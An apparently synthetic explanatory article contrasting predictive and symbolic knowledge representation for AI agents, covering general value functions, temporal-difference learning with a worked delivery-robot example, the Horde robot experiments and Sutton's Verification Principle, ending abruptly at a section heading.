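# Predictions or readable symbols: how to represent what an agent knows

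## Two answers to what an agent's knowledge consists of

Knowledge representation is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that studies the form in which a machine stores its knowledge of the world. The form matters because the machine has to act on, reason with and revise its knowledge, and because people often need to inspect it. Two forms have long competed. In one, a piece of knowledge is a forecast of what the machine will sense if it behaves in a certain way. In the other, it is a statement in symbols, similar to a sentence or a database entry, that a person can read and a program can combine with other statements by rules of logic. Some researchers want to use one form for everything, while others want to use both for different purposes.

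### Agents, experience and symbols

An agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions over time. For a robot that delivers parcels in an office building, the observations are sensor data such as camera pixels, distance readings and a signal from the bumper, and the actions are commands to its motors. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or the chance of each action, in each situation. A simple policy is "drive forward until something blocks the way".

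The robot's experience is its sequence of observations and actions. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from rewards), calls this stream "the agent's only access to the world" in *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI*. He says a mind can be described in experiential terms, which cover sensations, actions, rewards and time steps, or in objective terms, which cover things outside the agent, such as objects, people, places and distances. Much of the dispute is over which vocabulary to use for an agent's knowledge.

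A representation is anything inside the agent that stands for some state of affairs when the agent decides what to do, such as a number in memory, a pattern of activity in a neural network or a sentence in logic. A symbol is a discrete token, such as a word or a logical predicate, that stands for something and combines with other tokens by rules. Symbols need not be readable by people. For example, a program could create the token G17 for a pattern in its camera images that no person has a word for, and still reason with it. A representation is human-readable only if it uses symbols whose meaning its intended readers already know or can learn.

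### A doorway ahead

Suppose that the robot is rolling along a hall with a parcel and knows that there is a doorway ahead. Here is that knowledge as a prediction:

> If I drive forward, the chance of a bump within three seconds is 5%.

The sentence refers only to things the robot has, namely a way of driving, a bumper and a clock. It also fits a pattern from a short note by Sutton (2000), in which a prediction depends on the agent's current state, the policy it would follow, and an outcome that determines when to check the prediction. For the robot, these are its present situation, driving forward, and either a bump or the end of the three seconds, whichever comes first. The next section defines general value functions, which make this pattern exact. Nobody has to interpret the result. A single drive proves little, since a 5% chance allows for an occasional bump, but over many such drives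 the bumper should fire about one time in twenty.

And here is the knowledge in symbols:

> Doorway(d1)
> Connects(d1, hall, office)

The first line classifies d1 as a doorway, and the second records that d1 joins the hall to the office. If the program also has a rule that a robot can pass between any two rooms that a doorway connects, and the fact that the parcel is for someone in the office, it can work out a route through d1 even if the robot has never driven it. Staff can read the two lines, correct them, or copy them into a second robot with different wheels and sensors.

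Each version leaves out a lot. The predicted 5% chance of a bump would be the same for an open stretch of hall as for a doorway, and might be the same for a light curtain that gives way before the bumper registers anything. A defender of predictions would reply that representing a doorway takes several of them. For example, the agent might also predict that turning a little to the left raises the chance of a bump to 90%, and that going straight leads from tile to carpet. *When is a Prediction Knowledge?* (2019) describes this research programme, in which agents make many predictions tied to their own behaviour and relate them to one another to express something more abstract. This is a fair answer, but a person or a learning procedure still has to find the right set of predictions.

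The symbols don't specify how the robot could check, by looking or driving, whether d1 is a doorway. They also omit its width, whether the door is shut, and how sure the robot should be. Nor do they include "ahead". Since d1 remains a doorway whichever way the robot faces, the program needs a further fact, such as Ahead(robot, d1), which it must withdraw whenever the robot turns. The prediction already includes "ahead" because "forward" is relative to the robot's current position and heading. For the same reason, the prediction no longer applies once the robot turns, while Connects(d1, hall, office) remains true unless the wall is rebuilt.

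### Four questions inside the dispute

Arguments for either form often mix four questions: what gives a representation its meaning, who keeps it correct, what it can express, and who can read it. Answering one does little to answer the others.

A symbol in the robot's memory must get its meaning from outside the robot's logic, either from the people who read it or from a detector that connects it to camera images. If every "Doorway" were replaced with "G17", the logic would run exactly as before. Predictions seem to have an advantage here. In his 2000 note, Sutton credits them with a "clear, mechanically determinable meaning", because the agent can run the policy, wait for the outcome and compare it with the prediction. Some researchers who work on predictions find this insufficient. *Making Meaning* (2019) aims to challenge a proposal it identifies at the root of the programme, that value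 functions (learned estimates of future signals) hold the meaning an agent needs.

Connecting an agent's knowledge to sensing gives it meaning, but people may still have to do the upkeep. Sutton (2001) observed that robots of the time used visual routines to recognise doors and hallways, so their knowledge had a real connection to sensing. Yet when such a robot labelled something a doorway and then could not get through, it did not treat the failure as evidence against the label, and people had to make the correction. A day later, in *Verification, The Key to AI*, Sutton argued that if an AI cannot tell for itself whether it is working properly, some person has to make that assessment. The section on checking predictions covers his remedy, the Verification Principle.

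Symbolic systems can, however, do some of their own upkeep. Douglas Lenat led the construction of Cyc, a huge hand-built store of everyday knowledge. His *When Will Machines Learn?* describes how Cyc used what it already contained to detect subtle conflicts and errors and to find gaps. Similarly, if a floor plan in the robot's knowledge base gives the office no door onto the hall, the robot's program can flag the conflict with Connects(d1, hall, office). But this only checks statements against each other, so it would not detect that someone pushed a bookcase in front of d1 last night.

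Symbols are usually thought to express more than predictions can. "The Eiffel tower is in Paris" can be written in one line of logic, but it is far from obvious which sensations it predicts. Sutton's slides put that sentence and "Joe Biden is president of the US" at the opposite end of a list from "The 7th pixel will be blue in 3 steps", and he labels the distance between the two ends "quite a gap". Other researchers call the difficulty of stating general concepts as predictions the abstraction gap. Some knowledge is also hard to express in symbols, though this gets less attention. For example, it is hard to describe in predicates, at any useful level of detail, how a door gives under a push or how a loaded robot drifts on carpet, but fairly natural to represent such knowledge as a set of expectations.

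Whether knowledge is predictive and whether people can read it are separate properties. The doorway prediction above is readable only because it is written here in English. In a robot that learned it, the same knowledge might be a few thousand numerical weights that output 0.05 for a certain camera image, and they might predict another learned prediction instead of a bump. Symbols can also be readable or opaque, as G17 showed.

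### Knowledge as nothing but prediction

Mark Ring gives the boldest statement of the predictive view in *Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)* (2021), which he had largely finished by about 2013. He starts from an everyday belief, "my keys are in my pocket", which one can check by reaching in and feeling for the keys. Ring suggests that the belief is simply the prediction that if I reach in, I will probably feel keys. Because the prediction concerns a possible future, it can be correct even if I never reach in. He generalises this to what he calls the predictive knowledge hypothesis, that all knowledge is private and reduces to predictions about one's own stream of sensing and acting. Connects(d1, hall, office) would then be shorthand for what the robot expects to observe if it drives through d1.

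Ring bases part of his case on a criticism of Cyc. The project once asked visitors to its website to confirm statements that it could not resolve by itself. Some were plain facts, such as whether people speak Aramaic in Syria. Others were like "Most canes are heavier than most bed pillows". Hardly anyone has read that or weighed the objects, yet everyone can answer, and Ring attributes this to our ability to imagine picking them up. He concludes that Cyc lacked experience. The example is good evidence against the idea that a store of sentences contains all that a person knows about pillows. It is weaker evidence that all knowledge comes from this kind of experience, because the same list included the Aramaic question, which handling objects would not help anyone answer.

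Ring's support for the hypothesis is a thought experiment in which a simulated agent starts with pixels and touch and builds up to something like rooms and floor plans, with every forecast chosen by hand. He claims only that it is "not inconceivable" that the same principles could extend to knowledge of ancient Rome or mathematics.

Sutton's position is a little weaker, and it has changed. In 2000 he proposed that "much if not most of our knowledge" takes the form of such predictions. In later slides he uses the slogan "to know is to predict experience" and claims that all knowledge of the world consists of such predictions. He excludes mathematics on the ground that it is true in any world and so is not about this one. He argues that we gain information about the world only through our sensors and affect it only through our actions, so we know it only through experience, and everything we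 know about it is therefore a fact about our experience.

The last step is doubtful, because learning about something through a certain source does not make that source the subject of what we learn. Someone who knows the outdoor temperature only through a thermometer still has a belief about the air, not about the thermometer. Sutton grants that some things are built into an agent instead of learned, but he separates this from his claim that "everything is about experience", which the thermometer example calls into question.

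The predictive camp replies that useful distinctions must have practical consequences, an idea Ring traces to the pragmatist philosopher William James. If two beliefs about the air would never lead to different observations, whatever one did, it is hard to see how they differ. The two sides probably disagree mainly about this point. But James's view implies only that knowledge must make some difference to what an agent could observe, not that a list of those differences is the best way to store it. The robot may do better to keep the line Connects(d1, hall, office) and derive forecasts from it as needed.

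Sutton is not opposed to prior knowledge, although readers often think he is because of *The Bitter Lesson*, his 2019 essay on how AI researchers go wrong by building in human knowledge. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast by the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital, he said that there is nothing wrong with prior knowledge, that it has no reason in principle to conflict with learning, and that "they should be friends". He added that in practice they have been enemies, because people fond of existing human knowledge wanted it to win and so played learning down. He also called language, and learning from others, extremely important.

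Sutton objects to knowledge that stops changing. In the same conversation, he said that the big question for any knowledge-based system is what keeps its knowledge correct. He had been harsher in 2025, when the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel suggested that language models, having learned to imitate human text, give later learning a good starting point. Sutton disagreed because a prior bit of knowledge "should be the basis for actual knowledge". The two remarks are consistent. An engineer may load a floor plan into the delivery robot on its first day, but Sutton worries that the plan will stay the same after builders close up the doorway.

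### Knowledge in a public vocabulary

The rival tradition grew out of John McCarthy's 1959 proposal for an "Advice Taker", a program that people could improve merely by making statements to it, with little or no knowledge of how it worked inside. *Concepts of Logical AI* (McCarthy, 2000) defines this approach as one in which sentences in logic represent the agent's world, its goals and its current situation, and the agent decides what to do by inferring that some action is appropriate to its goals. The robot's two lines about d1 belong to this tradition, and a third, such as Closed(d1), can be added without retraining anything.

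Lenat took the idea to its largest scale. By the time of his article *CYC*, the work since 1984 amounted to a person-century and covered roughly 100,000 general concepts. In *When Will Machines Learn?*, he denied that writing knowledge in by hand was a rejection of machine learning, though he conceded that it might look like one. He saw the lack of a shared base of common sense as the main bottleneck for machines that acquire knowledge automatically, since a learner with some grasp of its subject can make better guesses and catch more of its own mistakes. Lenat and Sutton therefore both accept prior knowledge and learning, but they differ over which one the design should rest on and who maintains the knowledge.

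In his last years Lenat put more emphasis on trust. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes an AI that has curated pieces of explicit knowledge and rules of thumb, together with an inference engine, a program that deduces what follows from them. People can inspect every step of its reasoning and can document and audit the source of the knowledge used in each one. If the robot turns left at d1, a supervisor can ask why and get back the addressee's room, the connection and the rule. This is an advantage over the forecast of 5%, which comes with no such explanation. An audit can show whether the steps follow and who supplied the premises, but the robot will still drive into a wall if it reasons correctly from a false Doorway(d1). Lenat and Marcus expect that any trustworthy general AI will have to combine logic with large language models, which learn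 from text to produce plausible continuations.

This position is weaker than the physical symbol system hypothesis of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, which holds that manipulating symbols is both necessary and sufficient for intelligence. Ring contrasts his own hypothesis with theirs. A person can believe that robots should hold their knowledge in a public vocabulary, so that it can be audited and shared, without having a view on whether intelligence requires symbols.

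### Anything inside, symbols for people

The third position builds on this. Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021), in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, point out that people who call for symbols in AI usually have one of two independent motives: to give the system abstractions for its own reasoning, or to give people and machines a common language. They consider the case for the first unsettled, but find the case for a common language compelling either way. They propose that an agent with any kind of internal model should also maintain an interface in symbols that already mean something to its users.

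Kambhampati and colleagues argue by elimination. Without such an interface, either people must learn to understand the machine's internal representations, which they call a poor way to design our own future, or the two sides must exchange raw data such as images, videos and recorded movements. Raw data can work for tacit skills, and showing the robot a smoother turn may be the best way to teach it one. But teaching it "do not use the office door during meetings" through pairs of video clips, one good and one bad, would take a great many clips, and the robot might still learn a rule about the colour of the door instead. They conclude that communicating by raw data alone puts an intolerable load on people. Their short paper, meant to set a research agenda, does not measure that load, but the claim is hard to dispute for explicit rules like the one about meetings.

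They also reject symbols that the machine invents for its own efficiency, because there is little reason to expect these to match human concepts. People have to supply the vocabulary, and the system then has to learn what people mean by it.

This position is partly compatible with the predictive view. Sutton concedes in his slides that public terms are "clearly superior" for everything humans do "except perhaps for creating AI". Ring says in a footnote that readability is desirable in a knowledge base for human use but not essential to an agent's growing ability to understand and navigate its world. Kambhampati and colleagues could accept both remarks and answer that a delivery robot works among people, who may all need its knowledge to be readable even if the robot does not.

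The two sides could even agree on the order of construction. Sutton rejects writing in human abstractions first and linking them to experience later, which in his view has never succeeded at scale, but he allows that people could possibly build knowledge in once the agent has its own abstractions. An interface of the kind Kambhampati and colleagues describe could follow that order. The robot would learn thousands of forecasts about bumps, carpets and turns, and a separate component would learn to report "doorway" when they form a certain pattern. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that the symbolic account will only approximate the internal model and that the link between the two will be "noisy at best", so the supervisor can read "doorway" while the forecasts that steer the robot represent something slightly different.

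## Stating a piece of knowledge as a prediction and learning it

A robot that reports "doorway" from a pattern in its forecasts must first learn those forecasts. For each one, a designer or the robot itself chooses a signal to predict, a way of behaving, and a rule for how far ahead to look. These choices define a question with one right numerical answer, which the robot then estimates from its experience.

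### The general value function

Reinforcement learning already had most of what this needs. The usual agent receives a reward, which is a number that arrives at each time step, and its value function estimates how much reward it will collect from each situation if it follows a given policy. Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, let any other signal take the place of reward and called the result a general value function, or GVF. If we count time steps from now, the definition is

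> v(s) = E[ C₁ + γ₁C₂ + γ₁γ₂C₃ + γ₁γ₂γ₃C₄ + … ], starting in state s and acting by policy π.

The state s is the situation in which the robot makes the prediction. C is the cumulant, the signal that the prediction adds up, and C₁ is its value one step from now. C can be any number that the robot can compute from its observations, such as the current in a motor, or 1 when the bumper fires and 0 otherwise. A survey of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), suggests "did a loud bang just occur?" and "is there a tree visible in the image?" The tree example requires more than the bang, because some detector has to recognise trees before the robot can predict them.

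The prediction assumes a policy π, such as "always drive forward". The robot need not be following that policy at the time.

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much later readings count. If it stays at 0.9, each extra step of delay reduces a reading's weight by a tenth. The discount can depend on the situation, and the sum ends when it drops to 0, so a designer can use it as a stopping rule, such as "until the bumper fires". The robot carries on after the prediction stops. Sutton and colleagues compare this to a race in which the racer's spouse may care less about the finish than about when the racer comes home for dinner. The spouse can ask about that moment without changing the race.

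Finally, E stands for the expected value, which is the average over all the ways the future could go. We take an average because the same drive can turn out differently on different days.

The doorway prediction from the previous section, a 5% chance of a bump within three seconds of driving forward, fits this form. The cumulant is 1 when the bumper fires, the policy is to drive forward, and the discount stays at 1 until there is a bump or the three seconds are over, when it drops to 0. On any one drive the sum is 1 if the robot bumps and 0 if it doesn't, so its average is the probability of a bump. Because the discount depends on the state, the state has to include a timer for the three seconds.

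The 2011 definition also has a separate term for a value received at the end. In a game, for example, one can count 1 for each move and 0 at the end, which gives the expected number of moves left, or count 0 for each move and, at the end, +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Later versions usually drop this term because a cumulant that is zero until the last step has the same effect.

### The bus that comes within the hour

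The choice of stopping rule can let a prediction express knowledge about an event whose exact time is uncertain. In his note of 2000, Sutton imagines knowing that if you go to the street corner, a bus home will come within an hour. If it is now 12:00, the bus might come at 12:10 or 12:20, but it will have come by 1:00. He states this by conditioning on an outcome. You can wait until 1:00 and predict that the bus will have come, or wait until the bus comes and predict that the time will be 1:00 or earlier.

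The claim that a bus will reach the corner by 1:00 can be written as a general value function (GVF). The cumulant is 1 when the bus arrives and 0 otherwise, the policy is to stand at the corner, and the discount is 1 until the bus comes or the clock reaches 1:00. The value is 1 at noon, and it is still 1 at 12:55 if no bus has come.

Sutton objects to the alternative of dividing the hour into six ten-minute slots and giving each a one-sixth chance of containing the bus. This makes us state more than we may know, because "within the hour" doesn't imply that the slots are equally likely. It also loses the fact that the bus will come eventually. A program that treats the slots as six independent chances will compute a (5/6)⁶, or about 33%, chance that no bus comes. If the bus hasn't come by 12:55, the program will still give it a one-in-six chance, even though it is certain to come before the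 hour ends.

A better table would avoid the second problem by recording that exactly one slot contains the bus. Each empty slot would then raise the chance for each remaining slot, from one in six to one in five and eventually to certainty. Sutton grants that a more complicated representation could capture these dependencies. The outcome form needs only a single number, and it can leave out the details when planning doesn't require them. Someone deciding whether to wait ten minutes or walk would need the slots, and Sutton doesn't rule them out.

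The delivery robot could use the same technique at the doorway. It might predict that if it drives forward, its floor sensor reading will change from tile to carpet before its bumper fires. How long this takes depends on its speed and load, but the prediction doesn't have to include either.

### Learning the answer one step at a time

Suppose the robot drives straight at a wall and will hit it on its third step. The cumulant is 1 at the bump and 0 before it, the policy is to drive forward, and the discount is 0.9 until the bump, which ends the sum. One step from the wall, the next reading is 1, so the true value is 1. Two steps away, the same reading arrives one step later, so the value is 0.9. Three steps away, the value is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81.

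The 0.81 combines whether the bump will happen with how soon. The bump is certain, so 0.81 is not its probability. Similarly, Yan, Sarabi and colleagues (2026) point out in *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction* that with a discount below 1, the value for a type of machine failure need not equal its probability. The number can still be read as a chance, though. Sutton and colleagues suggest treating a discount of 0.9 as a 10% chance, after each step, that the prediction ends. The 0.81 is then the chance that the bump happens before the prediction ends.

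A robot that doesn't know these values can start with zeros and correct them as it drives. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Sutton published in 1988, makes a correction after every step:

> new v(s) = v(s) + α × [ C + γ × v(s′) − v(s) ]

Here s′ is the situation one step later. The robot first had the estimate v(s). A step later it can make a better one, C + γ × v(s′), which uses one real observation and its estimate for the new situation. The bracket holds the difference between the two, and the step size α sets how far the robot moves the old estimate towards the new one. With α = 0.5 it goes half way. Three runs at the wall give these estimates:

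| | Three steps away | Two steps away | One step away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any run | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After run 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After run 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| After run 3 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| True value | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

On the first run the robot meets nothing unexpected until the bump, so only the last estimate changes. On the second run it moves from two steps away to one step away, where the estimate is now 0.5. The better guess for two steps away is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the robot raises its estimate halfway to that, to 0.225. On the third run the estimate for the first position rises to half of 0.9 × 0.225, or about 0.10. After ten runs that estimate would be 0.77.

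TD learning is slow in this example. The robot could instead wait for the bump and then move every estimate halfway towards the discounted result that followed. This is the Monte Carlo method, and it would bring the estimate for three steps away to 0.71 after three runs. But it needs complete runs, so if someone calls the robot away after its first step, it can't use the drive at all, while TD learning can still use the move from three steps away to two. Complete outcomes can also vary a lot when the end is far off or the event is rare, which makes them noisy to learn from. However, TD learning passes errors in its later estimates back to earlier ones.

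Robots often use a compromise called TD(λ). It keeps a fading record of recent situations, called the eligibility trace, and uses it to correct several earlier estimates after a single prediction error. With λ = 0 it is the rule above, and with λ = 1 it is close to waiting for the outcome before correcting any estimates.

A robot with dozens of sensors can't keep a table with a row for each situation, because it almost never meets the same one twice. In the robot experiments described below, the program turns the sensor readings into thousands of features that are either on or off, such as "the front light reading is in this interval". Each prediction has its own weight for every feature, and the estimate is the sum of the weights whose features are on. The learning rule adjusts the weights.

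### What fixes the question and what only affects the answer

*When is a Prediction Knowledge?* (Kearney and Pilarski) divides a GVF's settings into question parameters and answer parameters. The question parameters are the cumulant, policy and discount, which specify what the prediction is about. The answer parameters are the step size and λ, which govern how the robot learns it. Sutton and colleagues also count the features and the behaviour that generates the data as answer parameters. Before GVFs, *Temporal-Difference Networks* (Sutton and Tanner, 2005) had already separated a question network, which linked each prediction to the data or to other predictions, from an answer network, which computed the predictions.

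In the wall example, cutting the step size from 0.5 to 0.1 only slows the robot's learning. The true value three steps from the wall is still 0.81. Cutting the discount to 0.5 changes that value to 0.25, because the discount helps define what the robot is predicting.

So two engineers can agree about what an estimate is estimating but disagree about how good it is. Sutton and colleagues claim a clear notion of truth on the grounds that a learned value function is accurate to the extent that its numbers match those of the function the question defines. They also admit that one can rarely measure the match exactly, a problem discussed in the next section. The answer settings still matter as the robot gains experience. With a limited set of features, the estimates that learning settles on depend on those features, on λ and on where the robot has been.

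Separating the question from the answer also makes a prediction somewhat easier to interpret. Kearney, Günther and Pilarski (2022), in *Prediction, Knowledge, and Explainability*, point out that the question parameters can be inspected even when the weights behind the answer cannot. An engineer who finds the number 0.81 in the robot's memory can look up its cumulant, policy and discount and work out what it predicts. Office staff could not do this, and Kearney and colleagues concede that the parameters give no intuitive explanation in words or symbols.

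### Many predictions from one stream of experience

The robot can behave in only one way at a time, but it may need to know what would happen if it behaved in many different ways. The target policy is the one a prediction assumes, and the behaviour policy is the one that chooses the robot's actions. Learning is on-policy when the two are the same and off-policy when they differ. In *General Value Functions*, Schlegel describes off-policy predictions as a form of counterfactual reasoning, because they concern ways of acting that the agent has not adopted.

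Suppose the robot is learning what would happen if it always drove forward, while it wanders about the hall, driving forward or turning left with equal probability at each step. Only the forward steps are evidence about this. The learning rule therefore weights each correction by the probability of the action under the target policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. This ratio is 1/0.5 = 2 for a forward step and 0 for a turn. A second prediction, about always turning left, uses the same stream with the ratios swapped. Each step therefore trains every prediction whose policy might have taken the same action, and the robot can run thousands of these learners at once.

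This works only because TD learning can use fragments. In the wandering robot's data, three forward steps in a row begin at only one time step in eight, so a method that needs complete forward runs to the wall would throw most of the data away. TD learning can use single forward steps, which make up half the data. Sutton and colleagues argue more generally that an agent's behaviour rarely matches a given target policy for more than a few steps, so efficient learning has to come from fragments.

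One difficulty with off-policy learning is that the ordinary TD rule can become unstable when a robot uses features in place of a table, and its estimates may then grow without limit. Around 2010, researchers found gradient-based versions of the rule that avoid this by keeping a second set of weights for each prediction. The computing time per step still grows only in proportion to the number of features, so a laptop can do the updates in real time.

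The other difficulty is a lack of relevant data, which no algorithm can fix. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that methods which use states have guarantees when the data cover the states and actions that the target policy would visit. Methods that ignore states and reweight whole sequences of actions need data that cover the target policy's entire trajectories. A delivery robot may be able to learn about a route it has never driven from end to end if it has driven every part of it, but it can't learn from its own data what is inside an office it has never entered.

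### Three sets of experiments on a robot

Sutton and colleagues built Horde, an architecture made of many small learners called demons, each of which learns one GVF. They ran it on the Critterbot, a custom-made three-wheeled robot that can drive into walls for hours without damage.

In one test, a single demon predicted how many time steps remained before the robot reached an obstacle. The robot cycled between driving forward, reversing and resting, in steps of about 30 milliseconds. The cumulant was 1 at every step, the policy was to drive forward, and the sum stopped when a front-facing infrared sensor passed a threshold. The demon's estimates followed the actual times closely in each of the three sensor ranges plotted. Another demon predicted how long the robot would take to stop spinning. The team moved the robot from carpet to a stand that held it in the air and then to a wood floor,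 and the demon adapted each time. It kept its prediction accurate as conditions changed, which Sutton had found missing in robots with fixed labels, though it did so for only one number and one sensor.

The demons in the off-policy test learned how to achieve something as well as what to expect. For 100,000 steps the robot chose at random between turning left, turning right and stopping, while eight demons each learned a policy to maximise a different sensor reading. The team occasionally paused learning to let each demon control the robot, and all eight learned to perform close to the best possible. A demon that controlled the robot while it learned needed about 25,000 steps, so training eight in succession would have taken about 200,000, twice as long as training them in parallel. The gain could be far larger with more demons. Sutton and colleagues mention running thousands on laptops,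 but they do not report how well those demons learned.

A final demon learned to seek light off-policy, from about 8.5 hours of random driving. When the team placed the robot in the middle of its pen, facing away from the lamp, it typically turned at once and drove to the lamp.

*Multi-timescale Nexting in a Reinforcement Learning Robot* (Modayil, White and Sutton, 2011) gives evidence about how many predictions a robot can learn at once. "Nexting" is a psychologists' word for the way people and animals continually predict what will happen to them next, such as the next note of a melody. The robot, called the Critterbot, followed the wall of a pen about two metres square and passed a bright lamp once per lap, roughly every 40 seconds. It learned 2,160 predictions in parallel, one for each of its 53 sensors and 487 of its features at each of four time scales. The time scales were about 0.1,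 0.5, 2 and 8 seconds, set by discounts (γ) of 0, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.9875. The time scale is one step divided by 1 − γ, so a discount of 0.95 gives a time scale of about 20 steps, or two seconds.

Each estimate drew on 6,065 features, and the laptop updated all the estimates in 55 milliseconds, within the robot's 100-millisecond cycle. Most of the improvement came in the first 30 minutes. After two and a half hours, the estimates for a light sensor rose before the robot reached the lamp and fell before the robot had passed it. The team reports the errors as curves rather than as one overall figure, and compares them with the lowest error any weights could have achieved on the same features, calculated afterwards from the recorded data. By the end, the error for the eight-second light prediction was almost as low as that minimum.

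This result is stronger evidence for the learning rule than for the quality of the robot's knowledge. The benchmark uses the same features as the robot, so both get wrong whatever those features fail to distinguish. The robot's predictions became less accurate for a while when its motors overheated and it stopped beside the lamp to cool. All 2,160 predictions assumed the same wall-following policy, so the robot learned nothing about what would happen if it turned round.

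Modayil and colleagues also tried the kind of stopping rule that the bus example needs. The robot learned to predict how much power its motors would use before it reached the light or about two seconds passed, whichever came first.

White, Modayil and Sutton (2012), in *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning*, then combined large numbers of predictions with several policies. A robot with 53 sensors chose randomly between driving forward, reversing, rotating either way and stopping. From this behaviour it learned 795 predictions, one for each combination of sensor, three discounts and five policies. Each policy repeats one of the five actions forever. A cycle took 45 milliseconds. To test the predictions, the team interrupted the random behaviour about every five seconds, followed one of the policies for five seconds, and compared the results with what the robot had predicted. The robot ran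 for 7.3 hours and spent half of that time on tests.

White and colleagues scaled the errors so that always predicting the average result would score 1.0. The mean score over all 795 predictions finished below 1.0, which they take to show that the predictions explain a substantial part of the variation. That mean alone supports only the claim that the robot did better on average than a constant guess. The scoring was a little harsh, however, because they assigned 1.0 to any sensor whose results never varied. None of the predictions diverged, although some had in earlier runs with larger step sizes.

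In their last experiment, the robot learned 1,000 predictions, each about a different randomly generated policy, with a cycle of 85 milliseconds on a desktop computer. The team could not stop to follow each policy and test its prediction, so they relied on an internal error estimate that the robot computes as it learns. They had already checked on a smaller set of predictions that this estimate rose and fell with the error measured in tests. They showed that a robot can learn predictions about 1,000 policies in real time and that, by the internal estimate, the learning made progress. They did not compare the 1,000 predictions with what would have happened if the robot had followed the policies.

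### Larger systems since then

Modayil and colleagues expected nexting to scale easily to millions of predictions within about a decade, as computers became more parallel. The number rose at first. According to a summary by Amii, an AI research institute in Alberta, the 2014 journal version made six thousand predictions, still updated ten times a second on a laptop. The later systems described here have grown in other ways, and none is a Horde with a million predictions.

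Horde gives each policy its own learner, which duplicates work when two policies differ only slightly. *Massively Scaling Explicit Policy-conditioned Value Functions* (2025) instead uses a single network that takes a description of the policy as input and can in principle estimate the value of any policy. The network can learn from data from any policy, as long as the resulting return is known. Listing all of a policy's parameters can make the network very large, so a more compact description records which actions the policy picks in a set of test situations. The method widens the range of policies but not the range of cumulants, because the signal is still reward.

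In applications to artificial limbs and laser welding, engineers specified by hand both what the system predicted and how it used the predictions. In *Discovery of Useful Questions as Auxiliary Tasks*, a 2019 paper, the agent instead discovers its own questions, in the form of GVFs, and learns to answer them alongside a main task, to help it learn that task. This leaves the designer less to specify. But a question then counts as good if answering it helps with the main task, so a delivery robot trained this way might never learn to predict anything about a side door it hasn't yet needed. Schlegel remarks in his undated notes that researchers have explored few uses of GVFs.

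Yan and colleagues applied the method to machines that wear out. Their cumulant is 1 for every step that the machine keeps running, so with a discount of 1 the value is its expected remaining life. Other GVFs give the probability of each type of failure. The machine chooses no actions, so these predictions aren't conditional on a way of behaving. They compared TD learning with the same network trained on complete outcomes, using their own simulation and NASA's C-MAPSS benchmark of engine wear. TD learning predicted both remaining life and type of failure better, especially when few records ran all the way to a breakdown. Engineers have to work with such incomplete records, and as with the interrupted drive to the wall, the network can still learn something from a short stretch of an unidentified engine's sensor readings.

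Value predictions have meanwhile become part of much more capable robots, though usually as a single signal. In *Value as Memory* (2026), learned values guide a general robot policy as it folds laundry or assembles a toy bus. In one example, the robot has lost its grip on a garment. With the method's usual stored values, the policy opens the gripper wider and prepares to try the corner again. With the same camera images but other versions of the values, it opens the gripper less. These examples were chosen to explain the method, so they show that a prediction can change what a robot does, but not how often this helps.

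The values need not come from the robot's own experience. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (2024) gives a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, the shuffled frames of a robot video and has it assign a value to each. The model needs no training on the task, and the method works across different robots. For someone who has to equip a delivery robot this week, that is an advantage over starting from zeros, though it departs from the programme behind Horde. The evaluation measures whether the values put the frames of an expert's demonstration in the right order, which is a narrower test than a GVF's accuracy. It suits tasks with a clear sequence of stages much better than tasks like wiping or stirring, which repeat the same movements.

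## Checking that a prediction is true, calibrated and useful

A robot can follow the learning rule for hours and still learn a bad prediction. Its features may leave out something important, or the building may have changed since it last drove down the hall. Sutton has argued since 2001 that the robot itself should discover when a prediction is wrong, and researchers studying predictive knowledge have developed several error measures it could use.

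### The Verification Principle

The principle that Sutton put forward in November 2001 is that an AI can build up knowledge and keep it correct only as far as it can check that knowledge without human help. His argument has roughly four steps:

- A large body of knowledge contains errors, and its parts interact in ways that nobody foresaw.
- Either the system finds and corrects these faults or people do.
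- People can look after only as much as they can monitor and understand.
- Therefore a system that depends on people for its corrections becomes brittle and unreliable once it outgrows them.

Sutton's motto is "Never program anything bigger than your head", and his evidence comes from games. Many early chess programs had rules for choosing moves in different kinds of position. As programmers added rules, the rules interfered with each other and needed constant maintenance. Programs that searched through future positions soon played better. Deep Blue, for example, confirmed that a move was good by finding that it led to good positions. But people had tuned the function that scored those positions, and Deep Blue couldn't assess it, whereas the backgammon program TD-Gammon improved its own scoring function. So a system can verify its knowledge at one level but not at another. Most planning systems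 of the time also didn't check their knowledge of what actions do. That does little harm in chess, but a delivery robot has to answer questions like Sutton's "If I take the bagel to Leslie's office, will she be there?"

The argument gives a reason to expect trouble in large systems, but the principle covers systems of any size. A caretaker can keep a ten-line floor plan correct for years. The step about people is also questionable, because a thousand people can maintain more than one person can keep in mind. Sutton could reply that dividing up the work doesn't prevent unforeseen interactions. That reply is persuasive for chess rules but less so for a list of state capitals, where a mistake about Illinois doesn't affect the entry for Ohio.

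Verification also takes a lot of work, as Sutton had acknowledged a day earlier. It is easy to write down that one can reach the lunchroom by going down a floor, but to verify this, a robot needs routines for finding the stairs, coping with a closed stairway and recognising the lunchroom. It also needs a separate test of whether it has arrived, because a routine can finish without reaching the lunchroom.

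Sutton illustrates this difference with a chair. A visual chair detector connects the word to sensing, but people still have to say which of its detections were right. If the robot can try to sit and measure how well that went, it can correct the detector by itself. The delivery robot could do the same with doorways by driving at whatever its detector picks out and testing whether the floor changes to carpet before the bumper fires. But the robot would then learn to detect things it can get through, and it would count detecting a locked door as a mistake, although the staff would still call it a doorway.

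### Knowledge taken on trust

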